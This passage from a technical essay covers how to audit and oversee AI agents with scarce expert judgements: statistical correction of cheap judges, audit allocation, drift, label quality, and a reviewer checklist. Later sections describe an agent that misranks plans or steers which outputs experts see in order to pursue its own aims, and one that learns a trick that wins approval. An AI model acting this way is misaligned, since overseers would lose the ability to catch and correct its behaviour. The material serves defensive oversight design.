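The difference H − G is −1 for 24 answers, +1 for 8 and 0 for the rest. Its mean is −0.08 and its variance is 32/200 − 0.08² = 0.154. The standard error is √(0.154/200), or 2.8 points, so the 95% interval is 77% ± 5.4 points, roughly 72% to 82%. This interval excludes the internal preference's figure of 85%. With the same pass rates, the margin would be 3.8 points if there were only 16 disagreements, all in one direction, and 8.7 points if there were 80, the most these pass rates allow.

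The interval is valid only if the audits are a random sample, the expert's verdicts are correct, nobody tuned the internal preference on the audited answers, and there are enough disagreements for the bell curve to be a good approximation. It applies to these 10,000 answers. For answers the agent has yet to write, the margin is barely wider, at 5.5 points, provided the agent and the questions stay the same.

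### How many audits the cheap scores save

If the developers ignored the internal preference, the expert's 76% on 200 answers would have a margin of 5.9 points. The 10,000 free verdicts reduced this only to 5.4. Developers can do somewhat better by giving the cheap verdicts a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar H + \lambda\,(\bar G_{\text{all}} - \bar G_{\text{audited}})$$

Bars denote averages. A weight of 0 leaves out the internal preference, and a weight of 1 gives the correction above. *PPI++* (2023) shows how to choose the weight from the data, and the ppi_py library does so by default.

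When there are so many cheap verdicts that their overall average is almost exact, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(H,G) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{n}$$

This is lowest at λ = Cov(H,G)/Var(G). Substituting that weight gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. The factor 1 − ρ² is also the share of the audits that developers still need for a given precision.

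| Correlation ρ | 1 − ρ² | Audits needed to match 200 without the internal preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 182 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 38 |

A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of audits needed for a given precision. In the example, the correlation is 0.52 and the best weight is 0.61, which gives an estimate of 76.6% with a margin of 5.1 points. That is as precise as about 275 audits without the internal preference.

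More verdicts from the internal preference would hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty is about how wrong those verdicts are, and only the expert can reduce it. A given correlation also helps less here than in choosing a plan. At a correlation of 0.5, the ten-plan shortlist gave most of the benefit of reading every plan, but the same correlation reduces the number of audits needed by only a quarter.

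### The limit for a judge no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, its verdicts can at best halve the number of expert verdicts needed. The theorem has these conditions:

- Both the expert and the judge give pass-or-fail verdicts.
- The audited outputs are independent random draws, and so are the outputs that only the judge sees.
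- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the verdicts, not the content of the outputs.
- The judge agrees with the expert on at least half of the model's outputs, but on no larger a share than the model's true pass rate.

Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so the saving is at most a factor of two, however many cheap verdicts there are.

To see why, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. The judge then makes as many mistakes as there are failures to detect. The table shows three ways the judge's ten mistakes could be distributed.

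| The judge's ten mistakes | Answers it fails | ρ² | Each audit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes all 10 bad answers | 0 | 0 | 1 audit |
| It passes 5 bad answers and fails 5 good ones | 10 | 0.20 | 1.25 audits |
| It fails 10 good answers | 20 | 0.44 | 1.8 audits |

All three judges agree with the expert 90% of the time, but the first saves no audits and the third saves almost as many as possible. The agreement rate, which developers often quote to justify using a language model as a judge, is therefore a poor guide to how many audits the judge will save.

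The limit on the saving is higher when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the greatest possible saving is a factor of 2/ε. In the example with 200 audits, the internal preference makes 32 mistakes and the agent makes 48, so ε is two thirds and the limit is a factor of three, while the actual saving is a factor of 1.37.

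Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings with language models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the savings factor stayed below two, and often well below, except when the leading models judged a far weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts raised the factor, but it still stayed below two for models as good as the judge. These models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. Dorner and colleagues suggest larger savings are possible where a task is much easier to check than to do, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

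Using a judge without audits is riskier still when ranking several models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A corrects 5 of the judge's mistakes, model B corrects 10, and neither makes new ones. Their true scores are 85 and 90, but the judge counts each correction as an error, so it gives A 95 and B 90 and ranks them in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. They also show that agreement of 85% guarantees a correct order only for models whose true scores differ by more than 30 points.

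A cheap classifier makes fewer errors if it decides only the cases where it is confident. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this to benchmarks for AI agents, which are expensive to run in full. One pass of a frontier model over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935. *EarlyEval* stops a run when a small classifier is confident that the agent will succeed or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs and predicted their outcomes correctly 95% of the time. Wrong predictions therefore affected under 2% of all runs, and the measured success rates changed by 1.1 points on average. However, the classifiers are trained on earlier agents, so they could mispredict the outcomes of a new agent that behaves differently. Continuing a random sample of the stopped runs to the end would reveal these errors.

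### Dividing a budget between two raters

The simplest policy in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* gives every output the same chance p of an audit. If a cheap rating costs $c_g$ and an expert rating costs $c_h$, the rate that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{D}{\mathrm{Var}(H)-D}}$$

D is the average squared difference between the two ratings. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is the share of outputs on which the two raters disagree. If D is at least $\mathrm{Var}(H)\,c_h/(c_h+c_g)$, the cheap rater isn't worth using and the expert should rate everything.

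The table applies this to a budget of $1,000, with cheap ratings at one cent, expert ratings at $10 and a true pass rate of 76%. The whole budget would buy 100 expert ratings. The calculation uses the plain correction, without the weight λ.

| Disagreement | Share audited | Cheap ratings | Expert ratings | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 4,894 | 95 | 70% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2,790 | 97 | 42% |
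| 16% | 8.5% | 1,169 | 99 | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 0 | 100 | none |

The expert still gets almost the whole budget in every row, but the rows differ in how many other outputs the audits can help to estimate. The formula assumes there are always more outputs to rate, which holds for a language model but not for an agent with only 100 plans.

Active allocation gives some outputs a higher chance of an expert audit than others. The optimal audit probability is proportional to the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on that output, and the expert rates every output above a certain level of uncertainty. Suppose the cheap rater is wrong on 1% of easy outputs and 31% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.56, so hard outputs should get 5.6 times as many audits. This achieves the same precision with about a third fewer audits than auditing all outputs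 at the same rate. If the cheap rater were wrong on 16% of both kinds, active allocation would save no audits.

Unequal chances would bias the average if each audit counted equally. The estimate therefore divides each correction by the chance of that audit:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(G_t + \frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}(H_t-G_t)\right)$$

Here T is the number of outputs rated by the internal preference, π is an output's chance of an audit, and ξ is 1 if the audit happens and 0 otherwise. An audited output that had a 2% chance of an audit represents 50 similar ones, so its correction counts 50 times.

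One experiment estimated how often a judge would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. Gemini 1.5 Flash served as the expert, and a much smaller Gemma model, trained on comparisons between other models, served as the cheap rater. The settings for the audit rates also came from those comparisons. Active allocation reached a typical error of five points with about 40% of the budget needed when using the expert alone.

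Active allocation was only slightly better than random allocation at a fixed rate, so most of that gain came from having a good cheap rater. The same was true in a test where humans judged whether answers were correct and supported by a source. Active allocation had a clear advantage only when the researchers kept just the quarter of the comparisons on which the cheap rater was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. It therefore beats random allocation when the cheap rater's error rate varies a lot between outputs and the developers can predict where it is high. Knowing the cheap rater's true errors would often have helped much more, so the main weakness was the rater's estimates of its own uncertainty.

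Without data from a similar task, the researchers had the expert rate the first 200 outputs to find the settings. An expert who has ten hours and needs an hour per plan can rate only ten. The fixed random rate needs less information and did better than expert-only rating in all the paper's experiments. Random choice also works well for ranking AI agents. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) found that the Elo system from chess was consistently reliable when tasks and pairs of agents were picked at random, though a newer rating method did better on real data from Atari games.

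### Why some audits must be random

Dividing each audited result by its chance of being audited works only if every output has some chance of being audited. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are wrong, but the internal preference gives them high scores with no uncertainty. If the expert audits only the 200 answers with the most uncertain scores, the audit may include none of those 100. Auditing more answers in the same order could miss them too.

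With 200 random audits, the expert finds two of the bad answers on average. The chance of finding none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

Developers can split the budget, for example by having the expert audit the 100 least certain answers and 100 random ones from the other 9,900. The chance of missing every confident error rises to 36%, but the expert also checks the answers most likely to be wrong. The two groups need different weights because each random answer represents 99 answers. If the expert finds 40 errors among the uncertain answers and one among the random ones, the estimate is 40 + 99 = 139 errors in 10,000, or 1.4%. Pooling the audits without weights would give 41 errors in 200, or 20.5%. The 1.4% estimate is rough because it depends heavily on a single error.

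A very low audit rate for confident outputs causes a similar problem. At a rate of 0.1%, the expert will usually find no confident errors, and any error found counts 1,000 times. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* shows that an imperfect audit policy causes little loss of precision as long as it isn't overconfident about outputs that are often wrong. A minimum audit rate for every output, such as 1%, limits this loss.

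### What a clean audit shows

If the expert finds no failures in n random audits, the failure rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of p, the chance of a clean audit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean audit at least 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the expert audits n answers and finds no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. After 200 audits with no failures, the bound is about 1.5%, which allows up to 150 failures among 10,000 answers. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 audits with no failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. If the expert finds one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

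The approximation is poor for very small samples. Ten clean audits give an exact bound of 26%, so an expert with ten hours can't rule out that a quarter of the plans are bad.

The rule also assumes that the expert recognises every failure. If the expert notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A good internal preference doesn't help much, because the failures in question are the ones it scores highly. Developers can also search deliberately for rare and serious failures, for example by writing questions likely to provoke them. Finding a failure this way proves that it can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use.

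### Signs of drift

An audit describes the internal preference at one time and on one kind of output. The table lists signs that the audit no longer applies. Checking for the first and sixth signs takes no expert time, so developers can do it constantly.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New outputs differ in length, topic or typical score | The agent or its tasks have changed | Audit a random sample of the new outputs |
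| The internal preference's scores rise while the expert's stay flat or fall | Over-optimisation | Stop training, return to the last good version and update the proxy |
| The gap between the two pass rates widens | A more lenient internal preference, or more bad outputs | Calculate the error rates on good and bad outputs separately |
| The correlation falls but the gap stays the same | The internal preference ranks outputs less well | Recalculate the weight λ and use longer shortlists |
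| Mistakes cluster in one kind of output | A blind spot | Audit that kind more often and correct it separately |
| The internal preference changes its verdicts on a fixed set of old outputs | Someone has changed the model or its prompt | Restore the old version, or rescore everything and repeat the audit |
| The expert changes verdicts on old outputs | A new expert or a new standard | Settle the standard before correcting anything else |

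The gap can widen even when the internal preference hasn't changed. In the example, the internal preference passes 95% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones. If the agent gets worse and its true pass rate falls from 76% to 60%, the gap grows from 8 to 17 points, even with the 95% and 50% rates unchanged. In that case the developers need to look at the agent rather than the internal preference. They must still update the correction, because subtracting the old 8 points would overstate the agent's pass rate by 9 points.

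With 200 audits per measurement and the disagreement rate in the example, chance alone can also easily make two measurements of the same gap differ by up to about eight points. If the gap changes by less than that, collecting more audits is better than retraining the proxy. Once a change is clear, the developers should drop the old audits from the correction, since they were collected under conditions that no longer hold.

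Separate corrections for each kind of output use up audits quickly. If the developers divide 200 audits equally among four kinds, the margin for each kind is about 11 points. They could instead remove a known bias directly, such as a preference for long answers, but this can make the judge less accurate if the expert shares that preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that length had a correlation of 0.79 with quality in a collection of human-scored summaries, and that correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best ones. The correction helped only on data where the true verdicts didn't show the same preference as the judge. Developers can check which case applies by including long and short outputs of similar quality in the audits.

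If the internal preference is a language model that samples its answers at random, it will normally change a few of its verdicts on old outputs. In the same paper, GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again. Developers should measure this rate at the start and react only to a clear rise.

Changes in the expert are harder to detect, because there is no higher judge to compare the expert with. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers, and that its organisers lose access to the original experts over time. Mixing a few old outputs into each audit, without telling the expert which they are, helps to distinguish a change in the expert from a change in the agent. If two of the ten plans an expert reads are old, this check takes a fifth of the expert's time and can reveal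 only a large change.

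## Supervising AI systems when each judgement is expensive

When an AI system needs fewer judgements, its developers can spend more on each one. This can matter more than the money saved, because a good objective is easier to design when each judgement can be expensive.

Suppose developers want an objective for training an agent to write research plans. An expensive objective can be stated in one sentence: three experts read the plan, check its references, run a pilot and decide whether they would fund the full experiment. A cheap objective has to be something a program can compute quickly, such as points for a control group, a large sample and a clear hypothesis. To make the cheap objective safe to optimise, the developers would have to foresee every way a bad plan could earn those points, whereas the experts only have to recognise a bad plan when they read one. The experts can also use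 the cheap checks, so a larger budget per plan never makes the best available evaluation worse.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it isn't clear how to write a suitable one. In *Reward engineering*, Christiano proposes a proxy reward model for objectives that are too expensive to evaluate often. He expected this kind of research to stay useful even if AI techniques changed.

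### What a training run can afford

Suppose evaluating an attempt costs c times as much as making it, and the evaluator judges a fraction f of all attempts. Training then costs 1 + fc times as much as the attempts alone. If c is 10, judging every attempt multiplies the cost by 11, judging a tenth of them doubles it, and judging one in a hundred adds 10%. So supervision costs less than the rest of training only if such an evaluator judges fewer than a tenth of the attempts.

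Human experts cost much more than that. If the agent writes a plan for ten cents and an expert paid $100 an hour takes an hour to judge it, c is 1,000, and a 10% limit on added cost allows one judgement per 10,000 plans. Developers who exceed such limits may lose to competitors who train on a cheap reward, so they may never use a careful method that needs too many judgements.

If training needs fewer judgements, experts can also make each one more carefully. If developers have 10,000 hours of expert time and training needs 120,000 judgements, experts can spend five minutes on each. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the fine-tuned proxies that fully recovered performance needed three to ten times fewer judgements than direct training. With that reduction, experts could spend 15 to 50 minutes on each judgement, which may be long enough to check a plan's references or redo a calculation.

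Agents may be able to manage with few judgements. Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?* points out that data on which actions lead to which outcomes, or on what people want, is easier to get than feedback on many of an AI system's decisions. For example, an agent can learn how experiments work without an expert, and needs the expert mainly to learn which results are worth having. It is still unclear whether current training methods can exploit this well enough.

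### Oversight as a matter of quantity

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris (2024) thinks the more central case is an AI system that takes many actions, any of which a human would eventually understand, but only after a prohibitive amount of work. Discussions of scalable oversight often focus instead on actions that humans could never understand. In Shlegeris's case, oversight techniques are meant to get better judgements from a given amount of human time.

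A reply under the essay describes an agent that fixes a bug, runs some tests and submits its code. The reviewer has to judge how good the fix is and whether it adds a security hole. Another reply clarifies that the reviewer doesn't need to know what the best fix would have been.

If such an agent takes a million actions and its developers have 10,000 hours of expert time, they can spend 36 seconds on each action, or an hour on one in a hundred. The time spent on an action determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than humans. He finds it implausible that reviewers would miss a dangerous action by such a model if they spent the whole project's budget on it, but very plausible that they would miss it on a practical budget.

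Reviewers who spend longer on each output catch more flaws but have time to check fewer outputs. Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs contain a serious flaw and the reviewers have 300 hours. The catch rates here are invented for illustration.

| Time per output | Outputs reviewed | Share of flaws a reviewer catches | Flaws found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3,000 | 2% | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | 300 | 50% | 1.5 |
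| 10 hours | 30 | 90% | 0.3 |

The best choice has the highest catch rate per hour, so developers need to know how the catch rate rises with time. Shlegeris suggests studying this, especially for tasks like checking code for backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in).

He also distinguishes low throughput, where the budget buys too few judgements, from high latency, where judgements arrive too late. Delays leave agents waiting idle for approval or training on feedback about behaviour they no longer show. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, but it shortens a ten-hour review only if they can divide the work.

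The essay suggests that if larger models learn more from each judgement, the best way to train early powerful systems might be to buy "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers buy today.

### Label quality against label number

Information theory gives a first estimate of what a better label is worth. For a question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, a verdict that is right with probability p carries

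$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information.

| Reliability of the judge | Bits per comparison | Comparisons that match one from a 90% judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 18 |

One comparison from a 90% reliable judge is therefore worth about 4.5 from a 70% reliable judge, if their errors are independent. Finding a cut-off among 1,024 doses requires 10 bits of information, so the agent needs at least about 19 answers from the better judge or 84 from the worse one. When all the answers are about the same question, it takes more of the weaker ones to match one from the better judge, because they partly repeat one another. A majority vote needs nine 70% judges to be right 90% of the time.

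At Lambert's prices, a human comparison costs at least 100 times as much as one from an AI model. If the human is 90% reliable and the model 70%, this price difference implies that developers should never ask the human, but only if the model's errors are independent.

Suppose that in one pair out of five, the worse plan is padded and every cheap judge prefers it. On the other pairs, each cheap judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the other judges. Each is still right 70% of the time overall.

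| Cheap judges voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors on padded plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

When cheap votes share errors, their majority is never more than 80% accurate, so one verdict from the 90% judge is more accurate than any number of them. The two columns are almost the same for up to three votes, so a small test of majority voting wouldn't reveal the problem.

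A similar limit applies to scores. If any two judges' errors have a correlation of r, the average of n judges is as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than five.

There is some evidence that AI judges are less varied than human ones. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. Some of this overlap may come from reviewers finding the same real flaw rather than sharing an error. But a panel of three AI reviewers raised only about half of the human panel's specific criticisms. An AI reviewer and a human overlapped 5.1% of the time, and 81.8% of the points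 that only AI reviewers raised were correct. Adding a second judge of a different kind is therefore probably more useful than adding another copy of the first.

### An experiment on mixing good and weak labels

Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured the trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained Llama-3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no questions about short texts. A correct label cost $1 in a made-up currency, and a weak label, from a model with half a billion parameters, cost $0.10. They trained on the weak labels first, then on the correct ones. The table gives the best result at each budget, averaged over three tasks.

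| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

On a small budget, it is better to buy many weak labels, because the model learns too little from a few correct ones but still improves with many weak ones. Once it has learned most of what it can from weak labels, the next dollar is better spent on a correct label. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each kind. On a large budget, weak labels aren't worth buying.

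Comparing the labels by information per dollar doesn't predict this last result. If weak labels are right 70% of the time, as they were in one of the paper's other tests, they provide 1.2 bits per dollar, against 1 bit for correct labels, and would be the better purchase at any budget. Shared errors probably explain part of the discrepancy, since all the weak labels came from one small model and buying more of them repeats its mistakes.

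Mallen and Belrose also found some support for using fewer, more expensive labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 to 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what the eight-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% after training on ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's training service required. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may have made such questions especially easy for it. The tasks also only required the models to show knowledge they already had, so an agent that has to learn an expert's taste in research plans may need many more labels.

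### When the evaluator is wrong too

Even an expensive evaluator can miss what matters. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on extending RLHF, Leike points out that AI progress makes harder tasks possible without making humans able to evaluate them. As systems improve, some tasks that are expensive to judge will become impossible to judge.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and rates both on the Elo scale used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The chances fall further for stronger systems.

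This limit applies to all supervision and is no reason to prefer a cheap evaluator, which would usually be even easier to fool. A larger budget per judgement can also narrow the gap, because it allows for tools, second opinions and a look at how the agent reached its answer. Seeing how the agent reached its answer matters because the agent often has information about its output that the expert lacks. For example, an agent can copy a plan from a single obscure paper, but an expert would have to search the whole literature to rule out copying.

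The agent could explain how it produced the plan, but learning to explain well also requires supervision. Arbital lists the expense of human feedback as a primary difficulty in training systems to explain themselves, because there are many possible explanations and people may need a different kind for each algorithm.

Training can make an expert's blind spot more harmful. Suppose 5% of the agent's plans contain a trick that always wins the expert's approval, while the expert approves half of the honest plans. If each round of training makes the agent imitate only its approved plans, the odds of a trick double every round. After five rounds, 63% of the plans contain it, and the approval rate has risen from about 53% to 81%. Developers who watch only the approval rate would think the agent was steadily improving. To notice the problem, they need verdicts from judges who work differently, for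 example by carrying out a few of the plans, and they need to keep those verdicts out of training.

### When the agent has other aims

Most methods in the earlier sections assume that the internal preference is an honest attempt to predict the evaluator's judgement. But an agent may instead rank plans by its own goals, for instance favouring those that give it more computing time. The expert then sees only the plans that the agent shortlisted.

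In the worst case, the agent ranks the ten worst of its 100 plans at the top. The best of those is about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean, while the best of ten random plans is 1.54 above it. The developers can guard against this by giving the expert five plans from the top of the agent's ranking and five random ones from the remaining 95.

| What the expert reads | Honest ranking, correlation 0.5 | Ranking with the worst plans first |
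|---|---|---|
| The agent's top ten | 2.24 | −1.3 |
| The agent's top five and five random plans | 2.10 | 1.2 |
| Ten random plans | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Including the random plans loses 0.14 when the agent is honest and gains about 2.5 when it isn't. The random plans also help check whether the agent's ranking is any good. At a correlation of 0.5, the agent's five plans should score about one standard deviation higher on average than the five random ones. A single batch is too noisy to show this reliably, but ten batches are enough.

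An agent that ranks ordinary plans honestly and misranks only the few that affect its own aims would pass this test. The developers have to check those few plans separately, which they can do only if they can guess which plans affect the agent's aims.

### Who should choose the queries

An agent often has the best information about which of its outputs are doubtful, because it has access to its own uncertainty and the shortcuts it took. But an agent that picks its own queries also controls what the expert sees. It can ask about harmless outputs until the query budget runs out, or ask the expert to compare two plans that both suit its aims, so that it benefits whichever plan the expert prefers.

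An overseer can choose which outputs the expert judges based on things the agent doesn't control, such as how much damage a mistake would do. The overseer may be a person or a trusted model that skims every output for anything suspicious. Skimming takes time, though, and an agent that has learned what looks suspicious can avoid it. Random selection needs no skill and the agent can't influence it, but the expert then spends most of their time on outputs with nothing wrong.

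Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and the expert can read 200. Of the outputs an honest agent flags, 10% are harmful, compared with 5% of those the overseer flags. A steering agent flags only harmless outputs, but it can't influence the overseer.

| Who chooses the 200 outputs | Harmful outputs found, honest agent | Harmful outputs found, steering agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 20 | 0 |
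| The overseer | 10 | 10 |
| Random draw | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 100, overseer 50, random 50 | 13 | 3 |

The mixture loses a third of the agent's best result, but it can still detect something if the agent is steering. If the agent can also predict the overseer's choices, only the random draw still works, so every scheme should include one. The draw must happen after the agent finishes the output, because an agent that knows in advance which outputs the expert will read can behave well on only those.

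It is less certain how much an honest agent's choices help in training. Mallen and Belrose let their model request correct labels for the examples it was least sure about. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, about the size of the margin of error, and it brought no gain at the other budgets. It also delayed training, because the model could make requests only after learning from the weak labels. If the gain is this small, the developers lose little by choosing the queries themselves.

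### Evidence that review is the bottleneck

Software companies already produce more AI-written work than people can review carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output per engineer with AI tools. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. Its data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

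The company reached its goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People carefully reviewed more pull requests by the end, even though the share they carefully reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that received written comments from a human rose from 39 to about 65. This increase of two thirds is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. On the same scale, the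 number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

If there was any damage, the company's records didn't show it. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also don't show how often a careful human would have overruled the automated reviewer, which could be estimated by having both review a random sample of changes in full. The evidence also comes from a single company that is unusually enthusiastic about AI and doesn't limit its spending on the tools.

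Academic publishing faces a similar problem. In the opinion piece *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) claims that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He adds that reviewers used to treat clear writing as a sign of clear thought. This was a quick way to judge papers when good writing took effort, but he thinks generative AI has ended the correlation. If he is right, reviewers have lost a quick way to screen manuscripts at a time when they have more need for one.

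The AI conference AAAI tried adding AI reviews to its human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. But 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. These are opinions rather than measured errors, but like the overlap figures for AI reviewers, they suggest using AI reviews alongside human ones.

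### A checklist for an oversight scheme

Developers and outside assessors can ask the following questions about any scheme that relies on a few expensive judgements.

1. **How long does each judgement take in practice?** Divide the hours the reviewers actually worked by the number of outputs they approved. If the answer is 36 seconds, the scheme can't catch a flaw that takes an hour to find.
2. **What share of known flaws do reviewers catch in that time?** Plant some and count. Even 20 planted flaws give only a rough answer: if reviewers catch ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%.
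3. **Would more time change the verdicts?** Have experts spend ten times as long on a small random sample. If they often reverse the original verdict, buy fewer and better judgements.
4. **Do the cheap judges fail on the same outputs?** Compare their mistakes on outputs the expert has judged, instead of counting how many judges there are.
5. **Can the agent influence which outputs the expert sees?** Some of the queries should come from a random draw that the agent can't predict.
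6. **Does training use every verdict?** If so, no independent check remains on whether the agent has learned to please the expert without doing better work.
7. **What happens when reviewers fall behind?** The agent can slow down, or its work can go ahead unread. Developers should decide in advance which outputs may do so, and never include irreversible actions among them.
8. **Who would notice that review had become superficial?** Approval rates won't show it. The share of reviews with written comments, the load per reviewer and the number of outputs no human has read are better signs.
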